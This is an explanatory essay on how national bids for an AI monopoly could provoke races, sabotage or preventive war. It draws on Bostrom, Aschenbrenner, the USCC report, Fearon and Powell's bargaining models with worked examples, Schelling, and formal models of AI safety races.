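# How bids to establish an AI monopoly can intensify races and conflict

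## What an AI monopoly would promise and why getting there is a problem

An AI monopoly exists when one state, coalition or firm has exclusive control of artificial intelligence far stronger than anyone else's. No one holds such a monopoly today. Since 2024, several writers and an official American commission have urged the United States to get ahead in AI and stay ahead, and some of them expect a large enough lead to end the dangerous competition over the technology. Before that lead exists, however, other powers can watch the attempt and may race harder, steal, sabotage or attack while they still can.

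The proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Most of the literature treats the United States as the leader, the power that is ahead or makes the bid, and China as the rival, the power that would lose if the bid succeeded. The logic is the same whichever countries fill these roles.

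### The case for a single controller

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people with no common power above them live in a condition of war, even when none of them is wicked, because each has to fear the rest. He thought they could escape it by setting one sovereign over them all. The argument extends easily to AI. If several states are building systems that might give the winner mastery over the losers, or that might slip out of human control, each would rather go slowly. But none dares to, because pausing gives the lead to whoever keeps going, and a treaty binds only those whom somebody can punish for breaking it. A single controller would have nobody to race, so it could take its time over safety. It could also stop others from building dangerous systems. The controller would only have to be less dangerous than the contest it replaces, although most people who make the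 argument also believe their preferred controller would be good.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The first benefit Bostrom lists is an end to arms races that could cause enormous destruction or extinction. His main worry is that a singleton might turn out badly, because no healthier society would then be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

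Bostrom thought that a singleton might grow out of one agency's technological breakthrough. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position such a breakthrough could create. Mateusz, in a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition of it as a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, and Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still did not get the political outcomes it wanted. A state could therefore have an AI monopoly and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

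Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a national strategy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military development into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 dead against an Iraqi toll of 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable military advantage. It might even be enough to defeat a nuclear power, because better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the missiles, and mass-produced interceptors would stop any that were launched. This would eliminate the country's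 second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Rendall and colleagues cite a counterargument from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could frustrate these schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

Safety is the other half of Aschenbrenner's case. He argues that in a neck-and-neck race, nobody can risk stopping to check whether the systems are under control. If the United States and its democratic allies led by about two years rather than two months, they could use some of that lead to pause, say for six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", a run of very fast progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. He has little hope for a treaty. Cold War arms control in the 1980s was stable, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither would have gained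 much by secretly building more, whereas a country that cheated and got a few months ahead in AI might gain everything. His plan is therefore for the democracies to build their lead first and offer China and others a deal only once it is clear that the democracies will win. They would offer noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a nonproliferation regime. He expects the others to accept because they would know they could not win.

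Five months later, a version of the idea reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises lawmakers on what trade with China means for national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, is for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority to fund AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI-related items a "DX Rating", which secures national priority for them. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found a broad bipartisan appetite in Washington for outcompeting China. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter on the day of publication that the call for a race rested on "threadbare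 evidence". According to Mateusz, Lovely objected that the Commission cited nothing to show that the Chinese government meant to build AGI and gain a decisive advantage with it.

The Commission's stated goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", which on its face is less than a monopoly. But its definition of AGI includes systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. An official in Beijing could reasonably see such a programme as a monopoly bid, meaning an open or secret attempt to gain an AI monopoly.

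### The transition problem

Mateusz separates several claims that people who favour racing tend to conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage first, that the country can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that the attempt is still its best option once everyone else has reacted. Someone could accept the first three claims and still think the attempt a mistake.

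The transition problem is the possibility that steps towards a monopoly raise the very risks that its advocates want to end. In 2005, Bostrom warned of the costs of creating a singleton by force "in a multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers", though he added that trying to prevent a singleton could also be costly. In his last footnote, Aschenbrenner predicts "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters" before their owner gains an irreversible lead. One purpose of his deal is to head off a last-ditch military attempt at sabotage, but the danger arises before the outcome is clear enough for the deal to be made. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war first.

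In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of the case for racing: superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to whoever has it first, and governments understand this. A rival government that accepts those premises must regard the leader's project as a threat to its existence. A rival might hold back from attacking if it did not grasp the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race either. It might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race is close and the leader's victory is in doubt. Or it might not know about the project, which Katzke and Futerman think unlikely given the scale of the work. They acknowledge that their critique applies only to people who believe in the decisive advantage. If AI strengthens states gradually, rivals can keep up by building their own and do not need to attack the leader's project.

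A rival that does decide to respond has four broad courses open to it:

- **Racing** means speeding up its own programme, perhaps at the expense of safety.
- **Theft** means copying what the leader has made. The prize could be the methods for training a model or the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Aschenbrenner thought that security at American laboratories in 2024 made this almost trivial for China.
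- **Sabotage** means covert or limited interference, such as a cyberattack that ruins a training run. According to the thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and the threat of this can deter such bids.
- **Attack** means open military force, against data centres and chip factories or on a wider front.

A rival can try to catch up with the leader through racing or theft, or hold the leader back through sabotage or attack. Racing and theft can defeat the purpose of a bid without any violence, because a leader whose rival is only two months behind has lost the margin for caution that justified the bid. A rival can also combine these courses, stealing to stay in the race while preparing sabotage in case it falls behind. Or it may do none of them, either because it thinks superintelligence is science fiction or because it concludes that resistance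 is hopeless and takes whatever terms it can get.

A rival's reaction depends heavily on how the bid looks from outside. A government can declare its bid openly, as the Commission in effect recommended. The rival then learns the aim and has time to organise against it, but the two sides can also bargain over a project that both acknowledge. A secret project gives the rival nothing to react to unless it leaks. If it does, the rival has to guess how far the work has gone and what it is for, and may assume the most dangerous explanation for what the leader conceals. A third form of bid is technology denial, which keeps a rival from goods or knowledge it needs to compete. The rival feels this loss at once, whatever the leader's own plans, and the leader may not think of the measure as a bid at all. Real policies mix these forms. For example, the list of proposals in the USCC report opens with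 the AGI programme and also includes a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies and its development of them.

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. It attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no present plan to fight. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example of preemption, and Germany's war against Russia in 1914 and Japan's against the United States in 1941 as examples of prevention. A preventive attacker believes war is better now than later. Promises from the stronger side do little to change this belief, because nobody can enforce them once it has grown stronger still (theorists call this a commitment problem). Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an unfinished superintelligence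 project "preemptive", but by this distinction it is preventive. The two would be harder to distinguish near the project's completion. If the leader's systems were improving week by week and could soon disarm the rival, a preventive strike and a preemptive one would have the same target and nearly the same timing.

Van Evera holds that real advantages in striking first and real windows of opportunity are very rare, but that governments often imagine them. A belief that AI would be decisive could therefore start a war even if it were false.

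### When strength deters and when it provokes

A bid can alarm others even if the bidder only wants to be safe. International relations theorists call this the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) credits Robert Jervis, who gave the idea its best-known treatment, with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) finds the dilemma milder when defence has the advantage over offence and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Cooperation is also more likely when a state loses little if the other side cheats and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

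AI looks bad on the first of these counts, at least if Aschenbrenner is right about its power, because the side that fell behind would have no defence. Researchers disagree about whether others could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out clearly from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race.

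Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two models of how rivals respond to a show of strength. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the deterrence model, strength makes rivals yield and concessions lead to war. A state makes concessions in the hope of better behaviour, but the other side infers weakness, demands more, and ignores the warnings when the first state finally stands firm. In the spiral model, strength makes rivals arm. A state threatens or punishes its rival in the hope of better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and turns more aggressive. The first state then concludes that it was too mild and makes more threats or imposes more punishment. This can bring two countries with only minor differences to the edge of war.

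The deterrence model and the spiral model both describe real cases, so it matters which one applies. According to the handout, firmness is safest against a state that is an aggressor and knows it. It also makes sense when the thing in dispute is cumulative, meaning that having some of it makes it easier to take the rest. AI that helps to build better AI is highly cumulative, which favours the deterrence model. On the question of aggression, the two camps disagree about the facts. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should assume an all-out Chinese effort, while Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American talk of a race could change that. A common error behind spirals, according to the handout, is the belief that other states will bandwagon, or join the stronger side, when in fact they band together against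 it. Aschenbrenner's final deal requires rivals to negotiate, so it may fail if that belief is wrong in this case.

In another set of notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that feed on misperception, not for those that arise from real competition for security. If an AI monopoly would leave everyone else defenceless, rivals who fear it are not misperceiving the threat, and the leader could not remove their fear by explaining its good intentions. A large lead may well deter others from competing once it exists, but the leader first has to get through the months or years when the lead is still small.

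### Why there is no direct test

No state has ever held a monopoly on superintelligence, so no rival has had to respond to one. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but that is a single case, and it involved a weapon whose effects the whole world had seen. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

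Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Formal theory can show which assumptions lead to a race or an attack, but not whether those assumptions hold. Analyses of the AI case consider practical questions that theory leaves out, such as whether a cyberattack could stop a large project, but they depend heavily on their authors' judgement. Laboratory experiments and war games let a researcher change one condition and watch what people do, although the players are not responsible for a country. Statistical studies cover many real disputes and wars, but the correlations they find may not be causal. Van Evera raises this problem about arms races, which go together with war but may not cause it, since mutual hostility could produce both.

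Historical cases give the closest view of how governments reason under threat, because documents sometimes show what leaders feared and why they acted. But it is easy to choose unrepresentative cases. Preventive wars are written about extensively, while a rival that quietly gave up against a stronger power may leave hardly any record, so a collection of famous disasters will make bids for dominance look more dangerous than they are. The recent conduct of governments and AI companies is direct evidence about AI, but it comes from a period when the lead was still open to contest. A rival that tolerates a small and uncertain gap might behave quite differently if it came to believe that the gap was about to become permanent.

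## Why a rival might attack before the balance of power shifts

A rival that expects to lose its power for good has a motive to fight while it still can. That motive alone does not explain a war, because fighting harms both sides and they could avoid the losses by agreeing on terms beforehand. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when two sides cannot reach such an agreement. They were thinking of armies and territory, but their main model requires only a prize, some chance of taking it by force, and a date after which that chance falls.

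### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players who have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. A weaker side gets a smaller share, but one it still prefers to war. An explanation of why a state attacked must therefore show both that it expected to gain and what kept the two sides from a bargain in this range.

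Private information is one such obstacle. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. If both players in the example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them they were wrong, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by explaining it. The leader in an AI race could face the same problem. If its systems had found a way into a rival's military networks, demonstrating this would show the rival which vulnerability to fix.

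An indivisible prize might also rule out a deal, and an AI monopoly looks indivisible because, by definition, only one power can have it. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often causes wars, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds as a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. They do not do this because nobody could make the loser accept the result. Powell therefore counts indivisible prizes as a kind of commitment problem.

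### Why the rival would not trust the deal

Fearon's account of preventive war rests on the commitment problem. A rising state would like to avoid an attack while it is still weak by promising to be moderate later, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that the rising state can demand and get better terms once it is stronger.

In this argument, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded. Similarly, China could have a motive to attack if it believed that an AI monopoly would let the United States dictate terms on Taiwan, trade or anything else, even if it did not expect an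 American invasion.

The argument also doesn't require either side to misread the other, as the spiral model does. Fearon's two states understand each other perfectly and agree about who would win a war. More openness would not help them, because the leader's incentive to break its promises comes from its new position. This leaves open whether the leader could find some way to bind itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines both private information and commitment problems as possible causes of war in the run-up to superintelligence, and describes commitment problems as the greater danger.

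Powell reduces the problem to a comparison. A rival attacks if

value of war now > all of today's prize + discount factor × what the rival can hold on to later

The leader can give the rival everything there is to divide today, but it can only promise a share of what there will be to divide later. The rival will believe that promise only up to the point where the leader would rather fight than keep it. If the balance of power shifts far enough in one step, everything the leader can give today plus everything it can credibly promise is worth less than what the rival could expect from war now.

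### A worked example

Suppose the leader and the rival divide a prize worth 1 in every period. A prize next period counts for 0.9 of a prize today (the discount factor), so the whole prize for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. The rival would win a war today with probability 0.5, but the leader's AI project will succeed next period and permanently cut that probability to 0.1. War itself lowers the rival's payoff by 2. After the shift, the leader sets the terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

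1. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.
2. If it waits, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, 1.
3. From next period on, a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to the rival, which is worse than nothing. The rival would submit to any terms, so the leader can leave it with 0.
4. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. This is less than 3, so the rival attacks.

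Both sides would do better than in a war if the leader could guarantee the rival four tenths of the prize permanently. The rival would have 4 and the leader 6, whereas war would leave each with 3 if the leader also loses 2 by fighting. But after the shift, the leader would have no reason to keep giving the rival that share.

Each extra unit of harm the rival would suffer in a war takes 1 off the value of attacking, while waiting remains worth 1. If that harm exceeds 4, the rival waits, even though it knows it will end up with nothing.

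So far the rival has been certain that the project will work. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the balance of power stays even, and the rival can still secure 5 minus the cost of war, the same as it would get from a war on even terms. For costs between 1 and 5, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × (5 − cost). At a cost of 2, waiting is worth 3.7 − 2.7q, which is less than the 3 it would get by attacking now once q exceeds about 0.26.

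| Cost of war to the rival | Value of attacking now | The rival attacks if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | about 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | about 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

A rival may therefore attack a project it expects to fail. In the second row, it would attack even if it thought the odds were nearly three to one against the leader succeeding.

The result depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. Powell uses a more demanding test, which assumes that the rival gets the most the leader could credibly leave it. Suppose the leader's losses from a later war would also be 2. The leader could then expect 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 from fighting, so it would accept any deal that gave it at least 7 and left the rival up to 3. Waiting could now be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the rival, which is more than the 3 it would get from attacking, so the two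 sides can keep the peace. If the leader would lose nothing by fighting later, the most it could credibly leave the rival is 1. Waiting is then worth at most 1.9, and the rival attacks under Powell's test too. A decisive strategic advantage would make the losses from war small for whoever had it, so the more complete the superiority a bid promises, the less the leader's interest in avoiding a later war can reassure others.

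In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the argument to AI and list three things a rival would be unsure of: whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. They see these doubts as grounds for hope, since the leader may only need to bring the rival's fear below the level at which it would fight. A rival that thought each of the three was 60 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the danger at about 22 percent, slightly under the 26 percent threshold in the example. But Fearon's model excludes the third doubt because it assumes every state uses whatever leverage it has. Without that doubt, the rival would put the danger at 36 percent and attack.

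### Projects that the rival cannot see

The example takes the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. They show that if everyone can see the decision to invest, the threat of a preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails.

With the same numbers, a leader that sets the terms before any bid gives the rival 3, which is what war would bring it, and keeps 7. If the leader bids openly, the rival attacks and the leader gets only 3 from the war, so it does better not to bid. A secret bid looks much more attractive. If nobody notices, the leader keeps its usual 0.7 this period and gets the whole prize from the next period on, worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7 in total.

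But the rival knows that the leader faces this temptation. According to Debs and Monteiro, it may therefore strike preventively even without conclusive evidence that the other side is arming. Secrecy also takes away the leader's means of calming the rival. The threshold of 0.26 assumed that the leader gives the rival all of today's prize, which a leader hiding a project can hardly do without revealing it. If the leader keeps giving the rival the usual 0.3 per period, waiting is worth 3 − 2.7q to the rival. That is less than the value of attacking, 3, for any q above zero, so the slightest suspicion is enough to prompt an attack. A rival that gained more from peace would be harder to provoke. If the two sides had been splitting the prize equally, and would continue to if the project failed, the rival would attack only if q exceeded about 0.44.

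The finding that visible investments are safe may not hold for AI. The threat of war can deter a project only if the leading country's government can call it off. A government can cancel its own military programme, but much of the progress in AI comes from companies competing for customers, which no government could stop as easily. To a rival, this progress may look more like economic growth, which shifts power whether or not anyone intends it. Seeing the project clearly could then make an attack more likely, by showing the rival that the danger is real. Powell finds something like this in the approach to war in 1939. Britain was unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and went to war as it became confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

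### Fear of surprise attack

The rival might also strike because it thinks the leader is about to. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. A sheriff could protect them both, but they have none. Repeated encounters do not help either, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to the next one.

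Powell treats the advantage of striking first as a shift in power like any other. A state that keeps negotiating immediately worsens its own prospects by giving the other side the chance to strike first. Suppose fighting destroys 20 percent of the prize and both sides care a great deal about the future. No peaceful division is stable if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

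In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear could build on itself until two sides with no other reason to fight attacked each other. The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). Schelling gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on.

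Schelling argues that fear does not build up in this way between fully rational players who know the same facts. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim of a surprise attack −0.5. He then adds a known probability that each player will attack irrationally or by mistake. If this is 0.2 for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8 for one player and 0.2 for the other, the player with the lower probability expects −0.14 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking. That player therefore attacks, and the other, who can foresee this, attacks too. If both probabilities are below 0.5, the players can see that neither has enough reason to attack, and thinking about each other's thoughts doesn't change that.

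The result changes if people act from nervousness instead of calculation, because each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous and more likely to shoot. It also changes if calm players depend on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a fixed budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more worried about an attack will set its system to react on less evidence. This raises the risk of a false alarm, so its opponent has more to fear and does the same. The cycle may settle down or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts. States watching each other's AI projects would face a similar choice about how much evidence of a breakthrough to require before acting, and that evidence would probably be harder to interpret than a radar screen.

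Schelling concludes that a player can be safer if he is visibly less able to surprise the other. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. A leader that follows this advice would help its rival detect and survive an attack, which is roughly the opposite of what a bid for decisive superiority does.

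Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such advantages mostly worsen other problems by narrowing the range of possible deals. He also considers it "farfetched" that two states would fail to coordinate if each wanted peace as long as the other did. If he is right, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in AI should be fairly easy to solve on its own, and the shift in power is the harder problem.

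### The leader's own reasons to strike

A leader whose advantage is temporary is also a declining power, and it can reason in the same way as the rival. Suppose the leader would win a war today with probability 0.9, but expects the rival to catch up next period, which would cut its chance to 0.5. At a cost of 2, attacking now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the leader waits, it gets at most 1 today. After that, a rival that sets the terms will leave it only the 3 that it could win by fighting on even terms, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The leader attacks, and would still do so at any cost below 8, double the cost that stops the rival. (On Powell's more demanding test, a rival that would also lose 2 in a later war could credibly leave the leader enough to make waiting worth 7.3, which only just keeps the peace.)

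Powell adds another motive, which doesn't require a shift in power. Holding off an opponent costs money in every period, and a state may prefer one war to paying forever. If two very patient states together spend 20 percent of their resources on deterring each other, and a war would destroy only 15 percent, at least one of them does better by fighting. President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he thought, the United States would have to ask whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

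People who favour an AI monopoly usually expect the danger to end once the leader is clearly ahead. By this reasoning, a leader that is ahead but not secure would have to either continue an endless, expensive race or attack its rival's programme, and the rival would know this.

### How well the argument holds up

Eisenhower did not start that war, and the Soviet Union went on to build its nuclear force. Many other large shifts in power have passed peacefully, so an expected decline is not enough to cause an attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but his claim leaves out the declining powers that never fought. Even for 1914, Fearon concludes only that fear of decline combined with other causes to make German leaders more willing to risk war. They feared the growth of Russian power,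 and Russia could not have made a believable promise to hold back in the Balkans, yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

The speed of the shift matters at least as much as its size. Suppose the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as before, but over eight periods, by 5 percentage points each time. The leader can then avoid war by giving the rival 0.75 of the prize in the first period, 0.7 in the second, 0.65 in the third and so on. The rival does as well by accepting each offer as by fighting, so it has no reason to attack even as it weakens. With these numbers, the first drop leads to war only if it exceeds about 8 percentage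 points. Powell reports a similar result for bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. Small concessions that cause small changes in strength do not lead to war, but a sudden jump can. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI would shift power gradually, over years in which governments could bargain, or in a jump of the kind that Aschenbrenner expects from an intelligence explosion.

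A rising state can also compensate the declining one by giving it more power. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. In AI, the leader might offer chips or access to its models. But compensation removes the danger only to the extent that it preserves the rival's strength, and a leader that gave away enough to remove the danger entirely would no longer have a monopoly.

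The example may also overstate the value of victory, because it assumes the winner keeps the prize for ever. Short of conquest, an attack on an AI project might only delay it. If victory secured the prize for only five periods before the leader recovered and took everything, the prize would be worth about 4.1 instead of 10. Attacking would then be worth almost nothing, and the rival would do better to wait. The victory would have to hold for at least nine periods to justify the war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related problem with the theory in general, which is that if the stronger state cannot keep a promise before a war, it is hard to see why it would keep one afterwards, unless the war has destroyed one of the two states.

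Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest reason to expect restraint. In the example, a rival never attacks if war would cost it more than 4, or 40 percent of the value of holding the whole prize forever, and by most reckonings a nuclear exchange would cost more than that. But Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of what is at stake. A government that expected to lose its independence might put that value very high, and Patell and Guest think it could accept a risk of nuclear war in order to survive. It might also hope to keep an attack small enough that the leader would not respond with nuclear weapons. And if a rival believed that the project would let the leader destroy the rival's nuclear forces, it would have to act before the project was finished, while those forces could still deter retaliation.

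## Models of AI races when the winner takes everything

Attacking is a desperate response to a monopoly bid, so a rival that still hopes to catch up will probably race first. Racing is also dangerous, because a project can usually go faster by taking less care. Since 2013, researchers have built a series of small mathematical models of this choice between speed and care. In most of them, the loser gets much less than the winner, as would happen if a monopoly bid succeeded.

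### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

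When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and the maximum capability is 1, a team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. The team values winning over losing by its enmity times the safety level. But it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At an enmity of 1, the gain and the loss balance when safety has fallen to 0.5, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, neither team benefits from going below full safety.

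With more teams, the safety level in this case is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams (or 1, if that is lower). Fewer competitors therefore make the race safer. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But enmity matters just as much as the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A government that bids for a monopoly hopes to reduce the number of competitors, but if it frightens those that remain, the race may end up as dangerous as it was before.

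What the teams know about each other also matters. For two teams and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts safety just enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it by cutting more. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, again up to 1. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could overtake it only by dropping its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 0.3 chance of success. Letting the leader win is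 worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to try.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead allows more caution. But if enmity rises to 1, the same lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. A bid that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not change the leader's safety level.

The finding that ignorance is safest depends on assuming that the smallest lead decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) assume instead that better performance only improves the odds of winning. Rivals who learn that they are close together still cut corners on safety, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are highly decisive, publishing everyone's capability is often safer than having each side know only its own. Emery and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness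 contribute to a disaster, so a careful leader can still be harmed by what a rival builds. For plausible parameter values, the more weight they give the loser's safety, the higher the risk, because laggards cut more corners and each side leaves some of the precautions to the other.

Advocates of a monopoly bid often assume that their preferred leader would be more responsible than its rivals. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this would help during the race. In its model, players can weigh victory against catastrophe differently, but they all choose the same level of safety restrictions in any equilibrium without randomised choices. If recklessness brings a large enough advantage, they may develop a dangerous technology even though they all care much more about surviving than about winning.

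### Accelerating or holding back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each country chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit, A. The other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

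A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to accelerate first but each still wants to accelerate if the other does. However large c becomes, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the rival has already brought the harm on both of them. Fear of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to end the race in this model. Each country also needs evidence that the other is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

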